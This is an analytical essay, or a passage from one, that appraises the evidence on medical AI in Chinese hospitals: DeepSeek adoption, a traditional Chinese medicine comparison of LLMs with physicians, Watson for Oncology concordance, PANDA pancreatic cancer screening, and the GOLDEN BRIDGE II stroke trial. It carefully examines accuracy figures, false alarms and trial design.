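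China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports West China Hospital's statement that its software drafted more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes a record. That saving is plausible for a long discharge summary, but not for a note on a six-minute appointment. The figure also depends on whether the hospital subtracted the time doctors spent checking the drafts. If doctors spent almost no time checking, the saving would be larger, but the records would be less trustworthy.

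At the West China Hospital of Stomatology, a model for oral pathology serves as a "cloud mentor" for junior doctors. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI application in healthcare* gives its accuracy as 80% to 90%. If this is the share of correct answers, the model is wrong in 10% to 20% of cases. Whether junior doctors benefit depends on how often they would be wrong without it, which the hospital's figure doesn't show.

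Some claims come from projects outside the hospitals. OhmyNews, citing Beijing's health commission, reports that community clinics have used an AI eye camera from Beijing Tongren Hospital four million times and found over 95,000 risks of chronic disease, or about one in every 42 uses. Many of these findings could be false alarms, as the earlier arithmetic on positive predictive value showed, so the useful number would be how many of these people turned out to be ill. A kidney-disease model from Peking University First Hospital reportedly raised treatment rates by 10% in 53 community institutions. Treatment is closer to what matters for patients, but extra staff or publicity that came with the project could also explain a rise. OhmyNews cautions that these results come from individual projects in Beijing.

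### How many hospitals have it

Estimates of how many hospitals have installed these systems vary widely, partly because they count different things. Chen and Miao report that some 90 hospitals had adopted DeepSeek by late February 2025, while Shen gives at least 300 by early March. China News Service reports that 98 of the top 100 hospitals had announced a large AI model by 30 April. Jiang and colleagues found 48 by the end of June, but they counted only DeepSeek and required some detail about its use, so both figures could be right.

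In September 2026, the National Health Commission said that decision support for general practitioners covered 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in the four largest municipalities (第一财经, *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用*, 2026). A county may count as covered even if only some of its clinics have the software. In November, 观点新媒体's *94%医院使用AI产品 AI辅助诊断已纳入医保全国推广* (2026) reported that 94% of hospitals used at least one AI product, but it named no source. That figure could include hospitals whose only AI product is a chatbot that directs patients to the right department.

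Surveys of staff suggest more modest adoption. In *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions, and 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek. The share was 47.6% in eastern China and 23.1% in the west. They recruited respondents through academic networks and online platforms, which probably attracted people interested in AI, so the true shares may be lower.

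Installation also doesn't guarantee use. In the same survey, 80.4% of respondents had never used DeepSeek to help write clinical records. Even if every user worked at an institution that had deployed it, only about half of the staff there had tried it for this purpose. Some of the others may have used it for diagnosis, which this question didn't cover.

A 2025 national survey from a hospital-management centre in Guangzhou, *2025中国医院AI应用现状与发展需求调研* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues), also describes hospitals' use of AI as exploratory and shallow. It found that provincial and ministry-run hospitals concentrate on innovation, while county hospitals use AI to make up for clinical weaknesses. The newsletter ChinAI similarly summed up China's adoption of DeepSeek as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

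If doctors make little use of the software, they have had fewer chances to defer to it than the announcements imply. A hospital could also go a long time without a serious error simply because few of its doctors open the program. A good safety record would be reassuring only if the hospital also reported how often doctors used the advice.

Leading hospitals are a poor guide to the rest. Jiang and colleagues suspect that testing and disclosure are worse outside the top 100, because the top hospitals have more experience with new technology and better channels for publishing information. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they had no data from other hospitals. Smaller hospitals may instead be installing systems developed and tested elsewhere. Med-Go, a medical language model from Shanghai East Hospital, is now in 46 community health centres in the city and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere,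 according to the hospital's team and local government information cited by China Daily. The health centres may well have better software than they could have built themselves.

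## Accuracy tests on past cases and written cases

The hospitals that published accuracy figures for DeepSeek didn't explain how they calculated them. Easier cases or more generous marking can turn a mediocre score into an excellent one. Researchers usually explain their methods, so their tests are a better guide to how often the software is right.

### How researchers build a test

Researchers can write test cases themselves or take them from hospital records. People who write a case know the diagnosis and tend to include every clue that points to it. Records are less tidy, but choosing the most complete ones can still make the test easier than diagnosing patients in a real clinic. To avoid this, researchers can include every eligible patient in order of arrival. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (2026), which tested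 DeepSeek as an aid to interns on 200 critically ill adults at a hospital in Guangzhou.

Each case also needs a reference answer, which the researchers treat as correct. For a tumour, this can be the pathologist's report on the tissue. A treatment plan can seldom be confirmed in this way, so the reference is usually what the treating doctor did or what a panel of experts prefers. If a test used Mrs Lin's record, the reference diagnosis would be pneumonia, and a model that gave that answer would get full marks even though nobody had investigated her enlarged lymph node.

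If the answer is a single diagnosis, researchers can count how often it matches the reference diagnosis. Longer answers need judges, who shouldn't know whether a doctor or a model wrote each answer because they might favour one or the other. Some researchers use a second language model as the judge, which is cheap, but it may give fluent writing a higher score than sound medicine. Many tests also ask doctors to answer the same cases. That comparison is fair only if the doctors normally treat such patients and have their usual time and tools.

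Few tests meet all these conditions. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a review by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, graded 353 studies published up to November 2025 and rated 235 low in quality and 24 high. It classed 120 of the 176 studies on decision support and treatment planning as cross-sectional, which typically means that researchers gave the model a set of cases once. Only nine of the 176 were prospective, meaning that they followed new cases as they came in.

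### Sixteen models and sixty practitioners of Chinese medicine

One of the more thorough comparisons on real Chinese cases is in traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). A TCM physician questions the patient, examines them, including their tongue and pulse, and then names a pattern of illness, called a syndrome. The physician chooses the herbs and doses based on the syndrome, so an error in identifying it carries over into the prescription.

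In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 349 outpatient cases from 62 hospitals and chose 60 for the test. They tested 16 LLMs available in September 2025 on all 60 cases. Sixty physicians took six cases each, so six physicians answered every case. The cases were previously unpublished, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them in training.

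Five senior specialists then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each of nine dimensions, without knowing who had written them: the TCM diagnosis, the syndrome, the Western diagnosis, the treatment principle, the prescription, its ingredients, their amounts, the instructions for use and the medical advice. Their scoring guide drew on the original records and the treatment the patients had received.

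The best general-purpose models outscored the physicians. On average across the nine dimensions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 points higher, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each scored about 0.63 points higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored above the six physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases. The models' lead was largest in medical advice and instructions for use, where several were more than a point ahead. The leading models matched or outscored the physicians on the syndrome, the prescription and its ingredients. The physicians did relatively better on the easier cases.

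Three of the four models built specially for TCM scored far below the physicians. One of them, BianCang, diagnosed the same lung disease in 42 of its 60 answers, including those for a kidney patient and a patient with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same decoction in 32 cases and diagnosed acute hepatitis in a patient who complained of a late period. The fourth, BenCao, beat the physicians' average in 46 cases, but Xie's own team had developed it from one of OpenAI's general models. A hospital that chose a model because its maker called it specialised could have picked the worst one in the test.

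The physicians were a weaker comparison group than their number suggests. Eleven were paediatricians, but the youngest patient in the 60 cases was 26. Another 18 practised acupuncture or therapeutic massage, but the selection included no cases of musculoskeletal disease or pain. The physicians could state a preference for cases close to their own field, but there may have been none for nearly half of them.

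The blinding was probably imperfect too. Xie and colleagues report that the models often added explanations in brackets, and that Gemini sometimes left some English in its Chinese answers, so an experienced specialist could have guessed which answers came from software. The models also wrote longer answers than physicians usually do, which probably raised their scores for advice and instructions. The specialists agreed least about the instructions for use, one of the two dimensions in which the models had their largest lead. These weaknesses probably don't explain all of DeepSeek's lead, but they make its size hard to interpret.

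### High scores and unsafe prescriptions

The highest-scoring models wrote prescriptions that many physicians would not have signed. Most of these models used more ingredients and a higher total dose than the physicians did. In the 37 cases where both groups prescribed bupleurum root, the models' average dose was 7.56 grams higher. Some prescriptions contained costly herbs such as ginseng, or scales from the endangered pangolin. The physicians more often planned a return visit and a change of prescription based on the patient's response, while the models tended to give a fixed answer.

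Each dimension counted equally towards the average, so an answer could score well and still be unsuitable. Clear advice about rest and diet could offset a wrong dose in the score, although it can't do so in a patient's treatment.

Xie and colleagues also found hallucinations, which are model statements that the record doesn't support. In a case of cough and throat trouble, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to the diagnosis and a herb for sleep to the prescription. A doctor short of time might well have left both in, because neither looks absurd.

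Some of their other examples are less clear. In a kidney case, GPT-5 added atrial fibrillation and a history of blood-thinning treatment, neither of which the physicians had mentioned. OpenAI's o3 model also mentioned blood thinners there. Two models, even from one company, are unlikely to invent the same unusual detail independently, so the physicians may have overlooked it in the record. Xie and colleagues compare these additions with the physicians' answers, but that comparison can't show who was right.

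They acknowledge that their safety review was mainly qualitative. They give examples of bad prescriptions but don't count how many of each model's 60 could have harmed the patient. A hospital would most need that count to estimate how much harm a doctor would do by signing every draft.

In a smaller part of the study, seven junior physicians answered the cases alone and then again with DeepSeek's suggestions. Their scores rose by an average of 0.84 points. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they learned from the suggestions or copied them. DeepSeek alone scored higher than most physicians, so a junior who copied its answers would probably have improved too.

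### Diagnosis and treatment in other tests

Outside TCM, diagnostic accuracy varies by specialty. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* describes a high-quality study of liver lesions, 300 from past records and 126 from new patients. DeepSeek-V3 classified them more accurately than junior radiologists did and was about as good as senior radiologists at diagnosing the most common form of liver cancer. In a weaker study of diseases of the cornea, DeepSeek-R1 got 65% of the diagnoses right, compared with 80% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for human experts. Deferring to DeepSeek might have made a junior radiologist more accurate in the first study, but it would have made an eye specialist less accurate in the second.

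In the tests that Jiang and colleagues collected, treatment scores covered much the same range as diagnosis scores, but the treatment scores mostly measured whether experts liked the plan.

The *ClinicalMC* benchmark (2026) combines the two. It uses Chinese and English patient records and follows a patient from the first diagnosis and treatment plan through later changes in treatment. When GPT-4 scored the answers, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest total on the Chinese records, 9.46, apparently out of 10. Human experts who didn't know which model had written the answers gave it 8.75 on a sample of 50 Chinese records. On a similar English sample, the experts gave one version of DeepSeek 9.00 and its reasoning version 7.60, so it matters which version a hospital runs.

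An average of 8.75 could come from answers that all have small faults, or from many perfect answers and a few dangerous ones. A doctor could safely skim the first kind of draft but would have to check every line of the second. Researchers could tell which kind they have by counting harmful errors per 100 cases, separately for diagnosis and treatment.

### Watson for Oncology and Chinese cancer doctors

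Researchers in China were comparing software's treatment advice with doctors' plans well before LLMs. IBM's Watson for Oncology took a cancer patient's details and sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Several Chinese hospitals entered the details of past patients and counted how often their own doctors' choice matched Watson's advice.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. It counted a case as agreement if the hospital's team of cancer specialists had chosen a treatment from either of Watson's first two categories. This rule is generous, because the more treatments Watson listed "for consideration", the more likely a match became.

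Agreement varied by type of cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites Chinese results of 79.0% for breast cancer, 96.9% for lung cancer and 89.1% for stage II colon cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement across 250 patients with colorectal cancer at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer. Despite the high overall agreement, doctors chose a different treatment for more than one in four patients in that group.

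Agreement rates for the same cancer also differed between hospitals. In *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (2020), Yao, Wang and colleagues reported that Watson's advice matched the actual treatment of 121 out of 165 patients (73.3%) with advanced lung cancer at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing. They attributed the mismatches partly to differences between Chinese and American practice. One drug they discuss is icotinib, which a Chinese company developed. A doctor who prescribed it could count as disagreeing with Watson even if it worked as well as the American choice.

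In the Chinese results for breast and lung cancer, the main reason for disagreement was economic. If a patient can't afford the recommended drug, a doctor who prescribes a cheaper one may be making the better decision, but the comparison counts this as a mismatch. It would also count it as a match if the doctor and the program both chose an outdated treatment.

Patient outcomes would be better evidence than agreement. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, considered prognosis as well as agreement in patients with gastric cancer. But outcomes in past records can't settle how good Watson's advice is either, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it. Such patients would tend to die sooner, which would make Watson's advice look better than it was.

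### Rare diseases and false alarms

An accuracy test with a proper reference answer can still mislead if it includes too many sick people, because the positive predictive value falls as a disease becomes rarer. If 1% of 10,000 patients are ill, a program with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 95 people but also flags 495 healthy people, so only about 16% of its flags are correct.

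Pancreatic cancer is far rarer, at about one case in 10,000 people, according to Chen Ran (2026) in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*. Even a program with 99% specificity would raise about 100 false alarms to find that one case. Doctors normally confirm the disease with a contrast CT, which uses injected dye. They can hardly see an early tumour on a scan without dye.

PANDA, which Alibaba's research arm developed with several hospitals, looks for pancreatic tumours on these ordinary scans. To mark tumours that are invisible on ordinary scans, its developers used patients who had had both kinds of scan. A radiologist outlined each tumour on the contrast scan, and software transferred the outline to the matching place on the ordinary one. The developers trained the model on data from 3,208 patients at a specialist centre in Shanghai. The model finds the pancreas, looks for a lesion, and then estimates what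 kind of lesion it is.

*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports several tests of PANDA. In one, on 5,337 patients from nine other centres, PANDA found 93.3% of pancreatic lesions and correctly cleared 98.8% of healthy people. The diagnoses came from pathology or two years of follow-up, which are much firmer references than a panel's opinion. But about two-thirds of these patients had a lesion, and half had the most common and deadliest form of pancreatic cancer, far higher proportions than an ordinary clinic would see.

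The researchers therefore also ran PANDA on past scans from 16,420 consecutive patients at the Shanghai centre. For this deadliest form of cancer, the sensitivity was 95.5%, the specificity 99.8% and the positive predictive value 56%. The cancer was still much more common in these patients than in the general public, with 44 cases, or about one in 370. Cao and colleagues calculated that in ordinary adults the positive predictive value would fall to about 10%, with 11 correct flags and 100 false ones per 100,000 scans. They argue that this is still better than mammography, for which they cite 4.4%.

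PANDA's best-known figures are a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% for any pancreatic lesion. The paper's abstract gives them for 20,530 patients, but they probably describe only the last 4,110, on whom the researchers tested an upgraded version, because the sensitivity for lesions in the first 16,420 was 84.6%, and even a perfect score in the second group would have raised the combined figure to only about 92%. The specificity also leaves out false alarms that turned out to be other diseases in or near the pancreas. That is defensible, because a doctor might want to know about those diseases, but a radiologist would see more alarms than the figure suggests.

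The benefit for patients in this test was small. Among the 20,530 patients, PANDA found two cases of the deadliest cancer that doctors had missed at the first visit, along with other tumours and many cysts. One patient had surgery for a less aggressive tumour as a result.

### PANDA in a hospital in Ningbo

The Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University began using PANDA in November 2024 on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. In *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, Wang reported for the New York Times that PANDA had since analysed more than 180,000 scans and issued about 1,400 alerts. The hospital's doctors decided that about 300 of these alerts needed follow-up. They found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage.

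About one alert in 58 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. R&D World, a trade publication, drew attention to the false alarms. If the 1,100 alerts that doctors dismissed were all false, there were about six false alarms per 1,000 scans, compared with roughly one per 1,000 in the published test. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the hospital may have used a different threshold or counted harmless findings differently. But the gap is large enough that other hospitals shouldn't plan their staffing around the published rate.

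The Ningbo doctors didn't defer to PANDA, since they rejected almost four in five of its alerts. But the head of the pancreatic department and his team reviewed those alerts. A small hospital might have nobody experienced enough to dismiss an alert, and would then have to send the patient for more tests. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have been frightened and tested needlessly. Even the Ningbo hospital didn't have enough staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up.

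The hospital's more recent results look much better, but probably because the cancers were counted differently. Xia Ying (2026), in *AI医生的“全科时代”来了*, reported that by early August 2026 PANDA had analysed over 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early. If both reports counted in the same way, PANDA found about 24 cancers in the first 180,000 scans and about 60 in the next 60,000, a more than sevenfold rise in the rate. The later count may include cancers that doctors already suspected.

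Xia also describes a clinical trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group survived for a year, compared with 49% in the control group. Such figures can mislead when one group gets its diagnosis earlier. If a scan finds a tumour a year before it would have caused symptoms, the patient lives a year longer after diagnosis even if the treatment does nothing. It would be better to compare deaths among everyone screened with deaths in a similar unscreened group.

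A larger study should at least show how many false alarms there are. FindATrial's *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer* describes a plan to run PANDA on scans from 400,000 people aged 50 or over at five sites in China, with positive predictive value as one of the main outcomes.

The same developers have since developed DAMO RADAR, a model that checks contrast scans of the abdomen for 146 conditions, which they published in Science in September 2026. If each check had a specificity of 99% and the errors were independent, about 77% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. Real errors would overlap, so the share would be lower, but a radiologist could still have many findings to review. According to Xia, the model isn't yet suitable for screening large numbers of people without symptoms.

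### What the tests leave out

Most tests give the model a finished record. In Xie's study, the models received the patient's complaint, tongue, pulse and test results all at once, and neither the models nor the physicians could ask further questions. Much of a doctor's work in a clinic is finding out what to ask. Even a model that was excellent at interpreting records would have missed Mrs Lin's warfarin.

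Ordinary records are also worse than the records used in tests. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites high rates of error in the diagnoses, operations and personal details in Chinese electronic records, as well as inconsistent coding and systems that can't exchange data. Researchers often remove incomplete cases before a test, but hospitals still have to treat patients whose records are incomplete.

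The patients may also be different. PANDA was trained on data from patients at a specialist centre in Shanghai, and Xie's physicians came from tertiary hospitals. A county hospital has different scanners, more patients who can't afford the first-choice drug, and fewer people with rare diseases. Before showing doctors any advice, the hospital could test the software by running it on a few hundred recent patients and comparing the results with their later diagnoses.

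Most of these tests also leave out the doctor who reads the answer. But Cao and colleagues had 33 radiologists read 291 ordinary scans alone and then again, at least a month later, with PANDA's results. Their average sensitivity for the deadliest cancer rose by 20.5 percentage points, and the trainees gained the most. PANDA alone was 34.1 points better than the unaided radiologists, so even with its help they were still about 14 points behind it. They must have rejected or doubted many of its correct answers.

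In that test, deferring completely would have been the best strategy. More than a third of the patients had the cancer, and a radiologist who accepted every cancer flag would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with about 10% in general screening. A registered trial, *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model*, is designed to record what radiologists conclude before and after they see PANDA's results, then follow patients to learn who had cancer.

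## Trials in which patients were treated with the software's help

In the reading test with PANDA, no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' conclusions. A more accurate reading helps a patient only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better. To test this, researchers have to give the software to some doctors, withhold it from others, and follow both groups' patients.

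Researchers also have to assign the software by chance, because hospitals that buy it early may be richer or better run, and their patients might do better anyway. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers assign whole hospitals or clinics, rather than single patients, to the treatment or the comparison. This suits decision support because a doctor who has seen the software's advice for one patient can hardly forget it when treating the next patient without the software.

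The GOLDEN BRIDGE II trial included 21,603 stroke patients in 77 Chinese hospitals. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that patients had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths in the hospitals that used the software.

### From the scan to the prescription

An ischaemic stroke happens when a blockage cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. Survivors risk having another. The best way to prevent it depends on what caused the first, so a doctor who gets the cause wrong may prescribe the wrong drug. If a clot formed in the heart because of an irregular heartbeat, the patient usually needs an anticoagulant such as warfarin. If the blockage came from a narrowed artery, the usual choice is aspirin or another drug that stops platelets from clumping, along with a statin to lower cholesterol.

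The trial's registry record, reproduced in MedPath's *An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, lists four functions of the software. It first finds the fresh damage on a diffusion-weighted MRI scan, where a new stroke shows up brightly. It then classifies the type of stroke and its mechanism, provides alerts and guideline advice for early treatment, and finally recommends ways to prevent another stroke. Each step can depend on the one before, so a mistake about the cause could affect the choice of drug.

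The trial tested an image-reading model combined with guideline advice, and it stopped enrolling patients in June 2023, well before hospitals began installing DeepSeek. Its results are not evidence for the language models that hospitals have added since.

The neurologists completed training before the study began, according to an American Heart Association press release carried by Newswise (2024). NeurologyLive also describes a two-week transition phase in which they used the system intensively before the hospitals enrolled any patients. The software was linked to every participating hospital's information system, according to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, so doctors probably had little to retype. Hospitals in the comparison group continued their usual care.

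Only secondary and tertiary hospitals with an emergency department, neurology wards and an MRI scanner could join the trial. The researchers excluded rural hospitals and any that saw fewer than 20 patients with suspected stroke a month. The trial therefore left out the smallest institutions, where the government wants diagnostic assistance to be nearly universal by 2030.

Every patient also had a confirmed stroke. The researchers excluded people whose symptoms had another cause, such as a seizure, and people whose scan showed no fresh damage. These exclusions are sensible in a trial of stroke treatment, but they remove the patients for whom wrongly detecting a stroke would matter most. If the software marked a stroke in someone who had actually had a seizure, and the doctor believed it, that patient would not appear in the results.

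The system was mainly meant to prevent another stroke rather than to treat the first one in its early hours. Li Zixiao, the trial's lead investigator, told the American Heart Association that he hoped to extend it to reperfusion therapy, which reopens the blocked artery. Some of the treatments it covered were due within 24 or 48 hours of admission or the first symptoms. Even these urgent treatments leave a neurologist far more time to question a recommendation than a doctor has in a six-minute outpatient visit.

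### Fewer new strokes and heart attacks

The main outcome was a new vascular event within three months of the first symptoms. A vascular event meant another ischaemic stroke, a stroke caused by bleeding, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. The care measure in the last row is the number of recommended items of care that patients received, divided by the number they were eligible for.

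| Outcome | With the software | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) | 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 of 11,054 (4.0%) | 576 of 10,549 (5.5%) | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care delivered | 77,049 of 84,276 items (91.4%) | 70,794 of 78,834 items (89.8%) | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

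A hazard ratio of 0.74 means that events occurred at about three-quarters of the rate in the comparison hospitals, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The absolute difference at three months was 1.05 percentage points, so hospitals had to treat about 95 patients with the software's help to avoid one event. By twelve months the number was about 68.

That benefit is worthwhile for a common disease, but no doctor would notice it. A ward that admitted 20 stroke patients a month would avoid one event roughly every five months, and nobody could tell which patient had been spared. A program that caused one extra event in 95 patients would be just as hard to notice. Hospitals therefore need trials, because a neurologist's own experience is a poor guide to whether such advice deserves trust.

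The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a confidence interval from a 7% to a 42% reduction. Zhang and colleagues also compared the groups hospital by hospital and found a difference of about one percentage point, with an interval from 0.4 to 2. That corresponds to treating 50 to 250 patients for each event avoided.

These intervals are wide for a trial with more than 21,000 patients because patients in the same hospital share doctors, habits and equipment. The 280 or so patients in an average participating hospital therefore provide less information than 280 patients each from a different hospital would. A rough calculation that treated all patients as independent would give a hazard ratio interval of about 0.64 to 0.86, much narrower than the published one.

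The main result has barely changed since it was first announced. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), a one-page summary from the conference where Li first presented the trial, gave 323 events in the software group instead of 320, and the same hazard ratio. Only 24 patients lacked follow-up at three months. The twelve-month result has more gaps. NeuroNews International's *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reports that 20,231 patients completed the year, so 1,372 did not, which is more than the 1,016 patients known to have had an event.

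### A small change in care beside a larger change in events

The software was supposed to prevent strokes by getting more patients the treatments that guidelines recommend. Delivery of those treatments rose by only 1.6 percentage points, while events fell by about a quarter. This raises the question of whether such a small increase in treatment could have caused the fall in events.

The score covers 13 items, eight early in the hospital stay and five at discharge. They include a drug against clotting within 48 hours, anticoagulants for patients with an irregular heartbeat, intensive statin treatment, drugs for blood pressure and blood sugar, and a test of whether the patient can swallow safely. Patients in the software group were eligible for an average of 7.6 items, so a rise of 1.6 points is about one extra item for every eight patients, or about 12 extra items for each event avoided.

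Suppose that each extra item went to a different patient, reaching one patient in eight, and eliminated that patient's risk, which no stroke drug can do. The overall event rate would then fall by about half a percentage point from the comparison hospitals' 3.9%. The observed fall was twice that, and some of the items, such as the swallowing test, do little to prevent strokes or heart attacks.

One possible explanation for the gap is that the extra treatment went mainly to patients at unusually high risk. Another is that prescribing of the drugs that matter most rose by more than the average, while other items stayed level or fell. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent vascular events* (2024), which summarises a MedPage Today report, partly supports the second explanation, as it mentions higher prescribing of statins, anticoagulants and dual antiplatelet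 therapy (aspirin together with a second such drug).

The software may also have improved care in ways that a score based on whether doctors prescribed a drug would miss. A doctor who better understood why the patient had a stroke might have chosen a more suitable dose, ordered a heart scan or explained more convincingly why the patient must keep taking the tablets.

The remaining explanation is that the real effect is smaller than 26%. A fall of 0.4 points, at the low end of the hospital-by-hospital analysis, would fit the change in care much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, planned the trial's size around a 26% reduction, and the published result matches that figure almost exactly. With such a wide interval, the match is probably a coincidence and doesn't make the figure more certain. The software and training together probably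 did prevent some events, but a hospital that adopts the system would be wise to expect a reduction of less than a quarter.

### Doctors who knew they had the software

The design paper describes the trial as open label, meaning that the doctors knew whether they were using the system. A second copy of the registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An AI-Based CDSS for Integrated Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, lists it as single blind, which often means that the people assessing outcomes don't know which group a patient is in.

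Blind assessment would help most with mild events. A death or a major stroke is hard to overlook, but someone has to judge whether a week of new numbness is a second stroke or a lingering effect of the first. An assessor who believed in the software might tend to call it a lingering effect in patients treated with the software's help. But if the hospitals using the software examined later scans more carefully, they would have found more small strokes, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

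The trial randomised only 77 hospitals, so one group could have ended up with better outpatient care by chance, even though the researchers balanced the groups by hospital grade and region. They acknowledge this limitation. Outpatient care matters a great deal here because much of the three months comes after discharge.

The design paper lists 80 hospitals at randomisation, three more than the results do. If any of the three withdrew because they disliked their assigned group, the groups would be slightly less comparable, but the loss of three hospitals out of 80 probably couldn't explain the whole result.

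Staff also enrolled patients after they knew which group their hospital was in. To join, a patient needed visible damage on the MRI scan, and one of the software's functions is to find such damage. Hospitals with the software enrolled about 291 patients each, compared with 270 at hospitals without it. If the extra patients had tiny strokes that an unaided doctor would have missed, the software group would have started with milder cases. However, there is no sign of this in the early figures on disability.

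The comparison also does not separate the effect of the software from that of the training, which matters to anyone deciding whether to buy software. One group received a program, training and two weeks of intensive practice, and the other received nothing new. Training neurologists in the guidelines and giving them a paper checklist might have achieved part of the same benefit. A third group of hospitals that received only the training would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

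BMJ Group lists Beijing Ande Yizhi Technology Co and five public bodies as funders. One of the public bodies is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also promotes the medical AI industry. Funding from interested parties is a good reason to want a second trial by a team with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make the event counts wrong.

### Disability, deaths and bleeding

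The researchers found no significant difference in disability or in deaths from any cause at three, six or twelve months. One of the physicians who rated the paper for McMaster University's evidence service called it slightly anomalous that stroke outcomes such as disability had not improved while other outcomes had. This is less anomalous than it seems, because the main outcome included new strokes. Most disability in these patients also came from the first stroke, which happened before the software was used. One event was avoided per 95 patients, so even if every avoided event would have left the patient disabled, the disability rate would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

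NeurologyLive reported preliminary figures in 2024 showing that 11.8% of one group and 9.6% of the other were disabled or dead at three months (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.97 to 1.59). The higher figure apparently belongs to the software group, since the article gives that group first elsewhere. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it were real, using the software would lead to one more disabled or dead patient for every 45 treated, or about two for each vascular event avoided. A finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with this harm as well as with no effect at all.

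At a European conference in May 2025, the investigators reported significantly lower mortality, 2% compared with 2.3% at six months and 3% compared with 3.5% at twelve. NeuroNews International put the fall in its headline. The BMJ paper, published ten months later, found no significant difference in mortality.

The likely reason is that the conference analysis treated every patient as independent. The P values it reported, 0.007 at six months and less than 0.001 at twelve, are about what a simple calculation gives on that assumption. An analysis that allows for patients sharing a hospital has less independent information, so a difference of half a percentage point may no longer be distinguishable from chance. Hospitals that cite the 2025 report to promote the system as life-saving are relying on a claim that the final paper doesn't support.

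Bleeding is the main danger of the drugs the software recommends, so it is encouraging that the trial found no significant difference in bleeding. But *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification*, which reused the trial's data, notes that the trial did not systematically look for haemorrhagic transformation (bleeding into the area damaged by the stroke). Doctors would probably have noticed severe cases because the patients got worse, but they may have missed milder ones in both groups, which would make a modest increase harder to detect.

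### How physicians and one blogger responded

The other McMaster raters were mostly impressed. One called the study a "really impressive implementation trial with strong results", and another valued its focus on preventing later events. Several doubted that the results would apply in other countries or better-resourced hospitals. One argued that decision support should help most where doctors often depart from guidelines. By that argument, Chinese hospitals with weaker stroke care could gain more than the trial hospitals did, since the comparison hospitals already delivered about 90% of recommended care.

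oc1dean (2026), in *Stroke Support System Linked to Fewer Vascular Events*, is a much angrier response from a blogger who campaigns for better stroke treatment. He objects that survivors want full recovery and that the researchers didn't measure it. They did measure disability, but he is right that the trial gives no evidence of better recovery. The news summary that he reproduces adds that the trial offered limited insight into severe strokes and did not analyse the length of hospital stays or the cost of admissions.

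The missing cost data weaken the researchers' claim that the system has "lower cost and greater sustainability". It may well be cheaper than sending specialists to train each hospital, but somebody has to pay for the licence, the connection to hospital records and the updates. Li also said that AI can save neurologists time, but none of the outcomes in the registry record measures doctors' time.

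### Whether the neurologists followed the advice

The registered outcomes also don't include how often doctors accepted, changed or rejected a recommendation. They cover vascular events, care quality, disability and deaths.

The care measure gives some indirect information. Doctors without the software delivered 89.8% of recommended care, so the software would usually have recommended what they were going to do anyway. Accepting its advice could change treatment only in the few cases where the doctor would have done something else.

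The measure also suggests that the neurologists did not accept all of the software's advice. Patients in the software hospitals still missed 7,227 items of recommended care, about two for every three patients. The software closed only about a sixth of the gap between usual care and complete care. It may have failed to prompt the doctor about some of the missed items. For others, the doctor may have ignored a good prompt or had a sound reason for overriding it. Ignored advice may have harmed these patients more than blind acceptance did, but we can't tell from the totals.

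The score measures whether patients received the care that the guidelines recommend, and the software recommends that same care. A doctor could raise the score by accepting every prompt, so a higher score doesn't prove better judgement either.

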